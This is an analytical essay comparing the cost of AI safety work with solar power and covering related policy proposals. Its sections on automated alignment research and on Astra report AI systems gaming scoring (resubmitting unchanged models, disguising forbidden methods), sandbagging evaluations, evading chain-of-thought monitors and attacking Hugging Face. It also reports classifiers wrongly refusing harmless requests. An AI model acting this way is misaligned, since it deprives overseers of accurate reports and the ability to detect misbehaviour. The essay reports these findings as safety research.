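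But whether the tax is negative depends on the comparison. Raw GPT-3 was hard to use because it just continued whatever text it received, so almost any training in following instructions would have made it more useful. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the fairer comparison is with a model rewarded only for being helpful, not for being harmless. That model would answer requests that the safer one refuses, and it would probably be at least as capable. InstructGPT's tax was therefore negative for most customers when compared with GPT-3, but probably small and positive when compared with a purely helpful version.

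An alignment windfall is a safety investment that a company expects to raise its profits within about a year. This definition is stricter than that of a negative tax, because a method can improve a product and still cost more to develop than customers will pay for the improvement. Human-feedback training meets the definition. Interpretability tools may also meet it, because they help engineers find faults by showing what is happening inside a model. A company will adopt a windfall without a subsidy if it knows the opportunity exists.

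### Reasoning models, 2025

Safety training reduced capability much more in some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set of examples had long reasoning before the answer, and the other had a short fixed thought before the refusal. The paper measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and harm as the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

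| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Or safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points and left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost capability.

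These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a large company would lose. Huang and colleagues added a short round of safety training to a finished model, while a company can mix safety examples with other training and keep adjusting its method. Also, one of the three accuracy tests has just 30 questions but counts for a third of the average. The results varied between models. With long reasoning, a second model lost only one point on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A third lost eight points and became no safer.

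*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) turns this kind of measurement into a formal definition. If *J*(*θ*₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J*(*θ*) is its performance afterwards, the tax is

*J*(*θ*₀) − *J*(*θ*)

when performance falls, and zero otherwise. A negative tax is impossible by this definition, so studies that use it will never report one.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, such as choosing better examples or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods available at the time helped but a slight loss remained.

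### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Instead of retraining its model, a company can add a separate system that checks the model's inputs and outputs. The main drawbacks in operation are then extra computing and wrongly refused requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system, built to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. That post and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* report that later versions refused far fewer harmless requests and used much less computing.

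| Version | Extra computing | Extra refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Intermediate design | 50% | Not given |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

The first version of the system would wrongly refuse about 3,800 of every million harmless requests, and the latest would wrongly refuse about 500. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a fortyfold reduction in computing relative to the intermediate design. Relative to the February 2025 version, the reduction is about 24-fold, in less than a year.

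Most of this saving came from a change of design. The intermediate version used an expensive classifier to read every conversation. The new one first applies a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations the main model has already made. Only suspicious conversations go on to the expensive stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had studied such two-stage systems and gave their cost as

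total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless requests that reach the second stage. They put the cost of a probe at an illustrative 0.1% of the main model's computing. If the second stage costs 50%, a total of 1% means that just under 2% of requests reach it.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and they cover only the cost of running the system. They exclude development costs, such as researchers' salaries and the $55,000 in prizes Anthropic paid after a public trial in 2025. They also exclude the estimated 3,000 hours or more that outside testers spent on the prototype, and another 1,700 hours of testing on the latest version.

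### A hundredfold cost on a few actions

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to much more expensive safeguards. Suppose a company's AI system takes a million actions a day at one cent each, for a total of $10,000. If 1,000 of those actions (0.1%) could cause a catastrophe, the company could give them to a specially vetted system that costs 100 times as much per action. Those actions would then cost $1,000 instead of $10, and the daily bill would rise to $10,990, an increase of only about 10%.

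The result depends on identifying the dangerous actions accurately. If the company has to treat 1% of actions as dangerous to be sure of catching the right 1,000, its bill nearly doubles. The same happens if the dangerous actions are ten times as large as the average one, which is plausible for tasks such as training a new AI model. Gooen suggests designing the work so that it has few critical steps, much as a firm lets only a handful of employees use its bank account. He accepts that the approach would fail if the risk were spread widely across tasks.

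### How the tax may change with capability

The safety investment a technology needs can change as the technology becomes more powerful. A safety tax function gives this investment at each level of capability, as a percentage of the investment in capability.

Suppose an AI system built with $1 billion of capability research needs $20 million of safety research, a tax of 2%. At $10 billion, it needs $3 billion, or 30%, because the old safety methods have stopped working. By $100 billion, researchers have found a general solution and the total needed is $5 billion, or 5%. A company that always spends 5% on safety spends enough at the first and last levels, but at $10 billion it has spent only $500 million of the $3 billion it needs.

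The shape of the function depends on the problem. Fire-resistant materials work in large buildings as well as small ones, so their cost stays manageable. Computer security needs constant spending because new software creates new weaknesses. The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept.

For AI, the peak might come when systems are moderately more capable than people. Weaker systems have less power to cause a catastrophe, and much stronger ones might arrive after researchers have worked out how to control them. In between, AI could speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. This is speculation, and nobody has measured the curve beyond today's systems.

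A large percentage can also mislead when the base cost is small. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If the computing for that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. These systems also don't compete for customers, so a tax that would make a commercial product uncompetitive could be affordable for them.

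### What the measurements leave out

Every measurement of the alignment tax is for an existing technique applied to an existing model. Human-feedback training works only if people can tell which answer is better. Leike expected the method to fail once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and thought that AI systems would then have to help with the evaluation. Reducing the tax of human-feedback training doesn't show how large the tax of its replacement will be.

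According to another comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, safety work may improve today's products on average while a safe version of a far more powerful AI remains much harder to build than a dangerous one. The measured tax would then be negative, but the tax on the more powerful AI, which matters most, would still be very large.

The measurements also cover only certain kinds of safety. Anthropic's 1% figure is for protection against people who want help with weapons, not against a system that pursues its own goals, which would need other methods. A harm score can be too broad as well. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, and many users would consider a refusal to answer it a fault.

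When Bell Laboratories built its silicon solar cell in 1954, anyone with a meter could check how much electricity it produced. The cell was far too expensive for most uses, but buyers knew what they were getting, and economists could later plot solar power's price per watt. Applying Wright's law requires a starting cost and a count of units produced, and neither exists for a technique that would make a far more capable AI system safe.

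## Whether AI safety could follow the path of solar

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, proposed in early 2025 that safe AI could become cheap as solar power did. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues that people dismissed clean power as a luxury for decades, until research, policy support and larger scale made it cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. Buyers then chose it out of self-interest. AE Studio thinks companies could choose aligned AI for the same reason. Its main precedent is human-feedback training, which companies adopted because it improved their products. It suggests that governments should reward early adopters of alignment methods, much as feed-in tariffs rewarded people who bought solar panels early. Rosenblatt (2025) published much the same text on the company's website as *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of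 AI*, a title that appeals to defence instead of climate policy.

*Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, a later essay by Jacob Steinhardt, makes a narrower claim. Steinhardt runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. He thinks thorough tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) are rare partly because they cost so much. METR, which measures the abilities of leading models, often spends person-months on a single set of tests. Transluce's tool Docent speeds up the analysis, and Steinhardt says its costs have fallen with use, as Wright's law predicts. He compares working on complex oversight today to investing in solar before it was competitive.

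Neither essay gives a series of costs and quantities for any safety technique, so there is no learning rate to check. The analogy depends on seven premises:

1. Safety comes in units that people can produce over and over.
2. Its cost falls because people use it, and not only because of research.
3. Improvements spread to competitors.
4. Buyers can check what they are getting.
5. Once the safe option is cheap, it displaces the unsafe one.
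6. There is enough time for the cost to fall.
7. The technique keeps working as AI systems become more capable.

### A unit of safety

The obvious unit for a safety filter is one conversation checked, and a popular chatbot needs millions of these checks a day. Some alignment experiments also come in small units. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, each trial trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

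But checking a large number of conversations isn't enough to make an AI model safe. Companies release new flagship models every few months and have to align each one again. If they miss a fault in training, every copy of the model has it. This looks more like building French nuclear reactors than making solar panels, because the reactor engineers lost much of their experience whenever the design changed. Chen and colleagues note that even the tests have to be chosen again for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models.

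Some of the work does carry over. The same automated system found improvements for ten different alignment failures, and its methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used to develop them. Alignment training might therefore resemble a single series of French reactors, in which costs fell until the next redesign. But the models in those trials were all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the trials provide little evidence of how much would survive a very large change.

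### Does use make safety cheaper?

Software can have a steep experience curve without learning. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a filter that costs almost nothing to run. If the filter checks a billion conversations, the cost is one cent each, and if it checks two billion, the cost is half a cent. The cost per conversation halves with every doubling, an apparent learning rate of 50%, but the company is only spreading a fixed cost over more conversations. A subsidy that doubled the filter's use would lower the average cost without improving the filter.

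Steinhardt's experience with Docent is closer to real learning by doing, because users bring new problems and the developers improve the tool in response. This is plausible, but the AI models that such tools rely on have also been improving, so without figures we can't tell how much of the saving came from use.

Research may also become cheap by itself, which would make a subsidy for users less important. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported giving this work to Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's AI models. Five copies worked in parallel on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and posted the result on a shared forum. A separate program then calculated, for each test, the share of the safety gap that the method had closed:

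share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero. The system also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic reports that on deception, Claude's best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers. Claude also beat the best human proposal on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is.

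Automated researchers were still much cheaper than human ones. Each used about $4 an hour of computing to run the AI model, while a human researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one human proposal that took eight hours. The $960 leaves out the processors used for training and the cost of checking the work. An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cost $22 an hour, but that figure included training, so the difference between $22 and $4 is not evidence that the price fell.

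If automated research keeps working, a government could get better safety techniques by paying for experiments, without guaranteeing anyone a market. That would favour technology-push over demand-pull. The two overlap, though, because customers who wanted a coding assistant or a chatbot paid for the development of the AI systems that do this research.

Automation works best on problems where results can be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people struggle to judge, because nobody notices their mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. Anthropic expects the difficult part of alignment research to shift from having ideas to evaluating them, which would increase the need for tools like Docent. Experience with evaluation tools and experience with automated research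 may therefore each make the other more useful.

### Copying by competitors

Software can spread between companies more easily than solar know-how did, if its owner publishes it. Anthropic released the code for its automated researchers so that other developers can use it to align their own models. A company that sells tools to several AI developers could also spread good methods, as the makers of solar factory equipment did. Chen and colleagues found weak evidence that sharing results helped their AI researchers too. When the five copies couldn't read one another's results, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

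Risky shortcuts can spread just as easily. Today's reasoning models write out their steps in ordinary language, and companies read this chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, partly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same part of the model several times without producing text in between. This saves computation but hides some of the reasoning.

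Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that several experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow how their models reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable. But other companies may not set the same limit, and they have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, since competitors can train on it.

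Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard might stop the shortcut from spreading, but companies would have to agree on detailed technical rules and follow them even though their rivals would be tempted to cheat. Solar manufacturers, by contrast, could copy one another freely because a cheaper panel still produced the same electricity.

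### Checking what was bought

A government that pays for AI safety has no equivalent of an electricity meter to measure what it is buying, and companies have an incentive to describe ordinary product development as safety work. One reader of AE Studio's essay asked whether officials could tell the difference.

The essay's list of ten alignment methods suggests that it would be hard to subsidize safety without also subsidizing more capable AI. At least four of the ten are ways to get more mathematics, common-sense or planning problems right, such as having a model revise its answers repeatedly. These methods may be valuable, but companies would pay for them anyway, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily a safer one.

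A government could instead pay for results on tests that companies haven't seen. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests in their experiment, along with separate scoring and an AI monitor that read each method's code. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden method. None of the 39 became a reported result, but a company competing for millions in public money would have more to gain from cheating than Claude did.

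Steinhardt compares public scores for behaviour such as deception to fuel economy ratings, which made cars comparable and gave manufacturers something to compete on. That could work well for faults that show up reliably in a test. But a capable AI system, unlike a solar panel, may behave differently when it is being tested, so its score is much easier to fake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught.

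### The developers who refuse

When solar power replaces 90% of a country's coal power, it removes about 90% of the coal emissions, and the remaining plants do damage only in proportion to what they burn. With AI, a single developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most others had adopted safety measures.

This matters most if the developers who reject a cheap safety technique are also the most reckless. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the total is

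1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.90 = 17.8%

A new technique then cuts the risk from each of the careful developers by 95%, to 0.05%, but the tenth developer does not adopt it. The total risk is still 10.4%, so adoption by 90% of developers removes only about 42% of the risk. If all ten had started with a 2% risk, the same adoption would have removed about 84%.

The best reply is that even a reckless company will use a safety technique if its alignment tax is negative. If the tax is positive but small, governments may still require the technique by law, since it is easier to require something cheap.

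Solar panels competed with coal, whose price has no long-run trend, but an AI safety technique competes with unsafe designs that improve every year and are getting cheaper too. A model with readable reasoning could therefore get cheaper every year and still fall further behind on price. Kahn cites studies in which looped models performed as well as standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If a large commercial model could achieve the same saving, a company that insisted on fully readable reasoning would need two to ten times as much computing as a rival that didn't, an alignment tax of 100% to 900%. The difference for Astra is probably much smaller, because OpenAI limited the looping.

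Checking AI's work presents a similar problem. If a safety check costs 10% as much as running the model, and both costs halve, the check still adds 10%. That percentage falls only if the cost of checking falls faster than the cost of running the model.

### Decades or doublings

Under Wright's law, the fall in price depends on how many times cumulative production doubles, however long that takes. At solar's average rates, a 90% fall takes about 8.7 doublings at 2.2 years each, or about 19 years, which sounds far too slow for AI. If cumulative use of a safety tool doubled every six months, the same number of doublings would take 4.4 years.

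That estimate assumes that production caused the whole decline in solar prices. If half came from outside progress, as the American wartime evidence suggests, faster growth would speed up only the other half. The fall would then take about seven years, and cumulative use would have to grow almost 19,000-fold. Both estimates also use solar's learning rate, and a safety tool's may be very different.

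Some learning is limited by how long each trial takes. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each trial was short, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Delay also does more harm in AI. A solar panel installed ten years late still avoids emissions from then on, whereas a way to control a very capable AI system may be useless if the system arrives first. In the comments on AE Studio's essay, one reader objected that the argument assumes such a system won't arrive soon. Another participant hoped there was enough time but didn't know.

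Another comment pointed out that the date isn't fixed. Governments and companies can slow down, which would give safety techniques more time to become cheap. But they can also bring the date forward, and subsidies for alignment methods that make AI more useful might do that. The commercial value of these methods, which AE Studio presents as their great advantage, becomes a drawback if time is short.

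### Keeping up with capability

Solar engineers could keep improving the same basic silicon cell for 70 years because sunlight stayed the same. Safety techniques have to deal with AI systems that change, and sometimes the change makes an existing technique less effective.

Chain-of-thought monitoring was one of the few ways investigators could work out how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI now monitors all external work in which its model Astra uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Yet it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

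This doesn't mean Astra is more dangerous overall. The evasion results come mainly from tests in which people asked the model to hide its behaviour, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also found it better aligned. But a lower count is less reassuring when the model has become better at avoiding flags, at least if the flags depend on its written reasoning.

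Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, so the looped design probably isn't the only cause. If he is right, a ban on looping would help only for a while, and some of the experience companies gained from monitoring older models would lose its value. OpenAI concludes it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its chain of thought.

Automated alignment research also depends on readable reasoning. Anthropic is fairly confident that it caught most of Claude's cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal its intentions in its chain of thought. It warns that future models may not do this.

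### Four kinds of safety work

The analogy is much better for some kinds of safety work than for others.

| Kind of work | Repeatable unit | Can buyers check it? | Closest energy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | One request checked | Mostly | Solar modules |
| Evaluation tools | One test run | Partly | Solar modules, with expensive installation |
| Information security | Few, apart from standard software | Partly | Rooftop installation |
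| Alignment of very capable systems | None yet | Not reliably | Nuclear plants |

**Misuse safeguards** stop people from using AI for purposes such as building weapons. They are the closest match to solar modules, because each check is small and companies can measure how much computing it uses and how often it refuses a harmless request. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper to run in less than a year. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Unlike solar modules, safeguards face people who look for ways around them. OpenAI retests its models against known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and keeps searching for new ones, so part of the cost is permanent.

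**Evaluation tools** are cheap to reuse but expensive to design. A company can run the same test thousands of times, and Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations to look for misaligned behaviour, works on many models. Designing a good test for a new danger is more like installing panels on an unusual roof. Steinhardt says mass-market demand is mostly for tests of problems such as offensive language and false statements, while demand for tests of subtle misbehaviour by agents is only beginning. Commercial growth may therefore lower the cost of simple tests much faster than the cost of the tests most relevant to a catastrophe.

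**Information security** protects AI models from theft and keeps them from acting outside the systems they are allowed to use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted its saved copies of the model. Encryption software is standard and cheap, but every company still has to secure its own data centres, staff and suppliers, and a single weak point can defeat the other protections. These local costs resemble those of American rooftop solar, where most of the cost of an installation remained after panels became cheap. Security can also conflict with other safety work, since hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

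**The alignment of very capable systems** resembles nuclear power. There would be few such systems, each could differ greatly from the last, and a serious fault might appear only after one was running. But France started with a proven American reactor, and nobody has a proven way to align an AI system far more capable than people, so a purchase subsidy would be closer to the American mandate for cellulosic ethanol. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that the methods on its list are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for such systems.

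Researchers can still practise on a smaller version of the problem. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, a weak AI model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

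The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that Claude hadn't worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial was an early one that tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. In a later, more successful attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to close 65% of the safety gap in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and researchers already had tests for all ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

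## Policies that could create demand for safer AI

Feed-in tariffs gave solar manufacturers buyers they would not otherwise have had. AI developers have few customers who will pay extra for protection against a catastrophe, so several proposals and a few new laws would have governments create demand for it. Each has a rough counterpart in energy policy.

| Energy policy | AI counterpart | What the government pays for or requires | Status in late 2026 |
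|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-in tariffs and purchase subsidies | Compute credits, grants, preferential contracts | Use of tested safety methods | Proposed |
| Government orders for early solar modules | Advance market commitments and prizes | A tool that meets a published specification | Proposed |
| Research grants | Britain's Alignment Project | Research projects | Running |
| Vehicle mandates | Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |
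| Emissions limits for carmakers | European Union rules for general-purpose AI | Tests and reduction of serious risks | In force |
| Official module tests | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Nuclear liability insurance | AI liability insurance | Cover for harm to others | Mostly proposed |

Experience with the tariffs suggests that a government should pay for measured results, reduce its support on a schedule as costs fall, and avoid sudden reversals. Spain's solar tariff paid for metered electricity but failed badly on the other two points. Results are also hard to measure under most of the AI policies.

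### Credits, grants and permits

In *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, AE Studio proposes that governments reward firms that adopt the best alignment methods or publish evidence that they have systematically tested new ones. The rewards could be compute credits (free or discounted use of AI processors), grants or preference in public contracts. Firms that did neither would face no penalty. AE Studio also suggests requiring data centres that are on federal land or receive federal funding to reserve a share of their computing for alignment research. It does not say how large the rewards should be or give a schedule for reducing them.

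The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed similar support. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, should sign contracts directly with the leading developers. These could include computing subsidies for their alignment teams. In *Compute in America*, Datta proposes faster energy permits, rather than money, for companies that meet AI security standards. A fast permit is valuable to a company that needs several power plants' worth of electricity, and it costs the taxpayer little. But once the data centre is running, the government can no longer withhold the permit if the company fails to maintain its security.

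Computing subsidies are hard to confine to safety. Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on computing for alignment, and the government gives it a $40 million credit for the same purpose. The developer can spend the credit on alignment, cut its own alignment budget to $60 million and use the $40 million saved to make its models more capable. Its accounts would show every subsidized dollar going to alignment, even though total alignment spending had not risen. The government could pay only for spending above last year's level, but it would have to check what each company counts as alignment.

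### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled what happens if a subsidy does leak into capability. In their model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys computing and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its own performance divided by everyone's total. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which costs every developer something. Performance *p* and safety *s* are

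*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing spent on each. The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly extra computing improves safety and performance, and *A* and *B* set how productive the developer is at each. Safety is measured as odds, so *s* = 9 means nine chances in ten that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponent *θ* represents the safety tax. If it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe, and if it is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

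If computing gets cheaper and a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). For example, if *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds start at 9 (a 90% chance of safety) and *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise to 10.7 (91.5%). If *θ* is 1.5 instead, they fall to 7.6 (88.3%), even though the developer has doubled its safety spending.

Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they let developers change how they divide their computing, as real developers would. With identical developers, cheaper computing reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and increases it if *θ* is smaller. A general computing subsidy could therefore do harm, and a tax on computing could do good. There is no good estimate of *θ* for the systems that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language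 models grew, but that is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

Subsidizing a single developer improves safety if the subsidy is large enough. Its rivals then can't compete, so it can win the race while maintaining a high level of safety. But as the subsidy grows, safety may fall before it rises, so a moderate subsidy can be worse than none. The result also assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it values a more powerful system for its own sake, it may keep sacrificing safety after its rivals have given up.

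Which developer gets the money also matters. If *θ* is fairly high, helping the most productive developer is safer than helping a weaker one, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. At the highest values of *θ* that Jensen and colleagues show, a subsidy that halves one developer's computing costs is worse than no subsidy.

In the model, subsidizing the most cautious developer often backfires. It helps if that developer thinks safety is difficult, its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the cautious developer differs only in expecting to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidize its less cautious rival. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, which uses the same model, suggests this is because a reckless developer responds to a cost disadvantage by taking more risks, while a cautious one gives up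 less of its safety.

These results come from computer searches over many parameter values, not from mathematical proofs. The model also covers a single race and keeps *A*, the productivity of safety work, constant, so it leaves out the learning that could make a safety subsidy resemble a solar subsidy. It is a good argument against subsidizing computing without conditions, but not against subsidizing safety techniques that get cheaper with use. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount.

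### Promises to buy

In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it to a published specification. Suppose a tool for finding hidden faults in AI models would cost $60 million to develop, with a 30% chance of success, and ordinary customers would pay $100 million for it. The expected revenue is $30 million, so no company will try. If the government promises to spend another $150 million on a working tool, the expected revenue rises to $75 million and the project is worth attempting. The government pays nothing if the project fails.

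IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) proposes such commitments, along with prizes, for interpretability research. Defence and intelligence agencies would specify what they want to be able to see inside a model, and prizes could reward progress on separate parts of the problem, such as tracing the circuits behind a particular behaviour. IFP favours this approach because researchers disagree about which methods will work, and a grant programme might fund the wrong one.

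This design follows two of the lessons from solar. The government pays only for results, and the commitment has a fixed maximum, so it can't grow out of control as Spain's tariff did. But the danger of reversal is greater, because companies spend money years before they are paid. A promise that depends on a future vote in Congress is worth much less to them than money Congress has already set aside.

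The hard part of promising to buy a product before it exists is specifying what it must do. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies were already close to finishing suitable vaccines, and clinical trials could show whether they worked. Interpretability has no equivalent of a clinical trial. A tool could find every fault that testers had planted in a model and still miss faults that arise naturally.

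A contest between opponents could be a better test. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes one for verification technology, which would let countries check how their rivals use AI data centres without seeing their secrets. Teams would each get a small computing cluster and agree on mock limits on its use. They would win prizes for breaking the agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken it. The specification would become harder to meet as teams got better at cheating. By some estimates only about 50 people work on this technology, so even a modest prize could enlarge the field considerably.

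Governments also buy AI for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the US defence department keep testing the models it buys, because they can perform worse under attack or with unfamiliar data. That would create repeat business for evaluators. Most of the work would probably be testing reliability in military tasks, which only partly overlaps with testing for catastrophic risks.

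### Research funding

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had about £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. The £27 million is less than 0.2% of the €18 billion that Germany spent from its federal budget on renewable tariffs in 2024.

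The United States could spend more, though some of the money would go to testing rather than research. Fist and Khan want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. They report that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has recommended $50 million to $100 million.

Grants are a technology-push policy, so they can support ideas that no customer would buy yet. This suits work on aligning very capable systems, for which nobody can write a specification. But grants pay for effort instead of results. They are also easy to cut, as American solar research was in the early 1980s, and a research team that breaks up is hard to reassemble.

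### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has created the clearest guaranteed market for checking AI safety. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Cooley, 2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

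Demand for audits under the Illinois law should be steadier than demand for solar panels was under Europe's feed-in tariffs. The same companies must be audited every year, whatever the price, and they gain nothing by rushing to beat a deadline. The law also doesn't need a schedule for reducing support, because almost no public money goes to the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the law's delayed start gives auditors roughly a year and a half to hire and train people.

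The market will be very small, however. If eight developers qualify, auditors will complete eight audits in 2028, and the cumulative total will reach 16 by the end of 2029, 32 in 2031 and 64 in 2035. At a 20% learning rate, those three doublings would cut the cost of an audit by about half in seven years. Solar's cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years because sales kept growing, but the number of audits per year will grow only if more developers qualify. Each audit may also cover new models, so some of the experience from earlier audits could be lost.

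The scope of the audits may limit the benefit further. Cooley reports that auditors must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. A company could pass even if its model had a dangerous fault that nobody knew how to find. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has argued that existing tests for the most dangerous capabilities are inadequate and that evaluation isn't mature enough for the role governments expect it to play. Auditors can at least check controls today, whereas if Illinois had required proof that a model was safe, its law might have failed as the cellulosic ethanol mandate did.

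The penalties are also low. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An electric car mandate with fines that low would lead to few sales, although an AI developer that skipped its audit would also risk its reputation.

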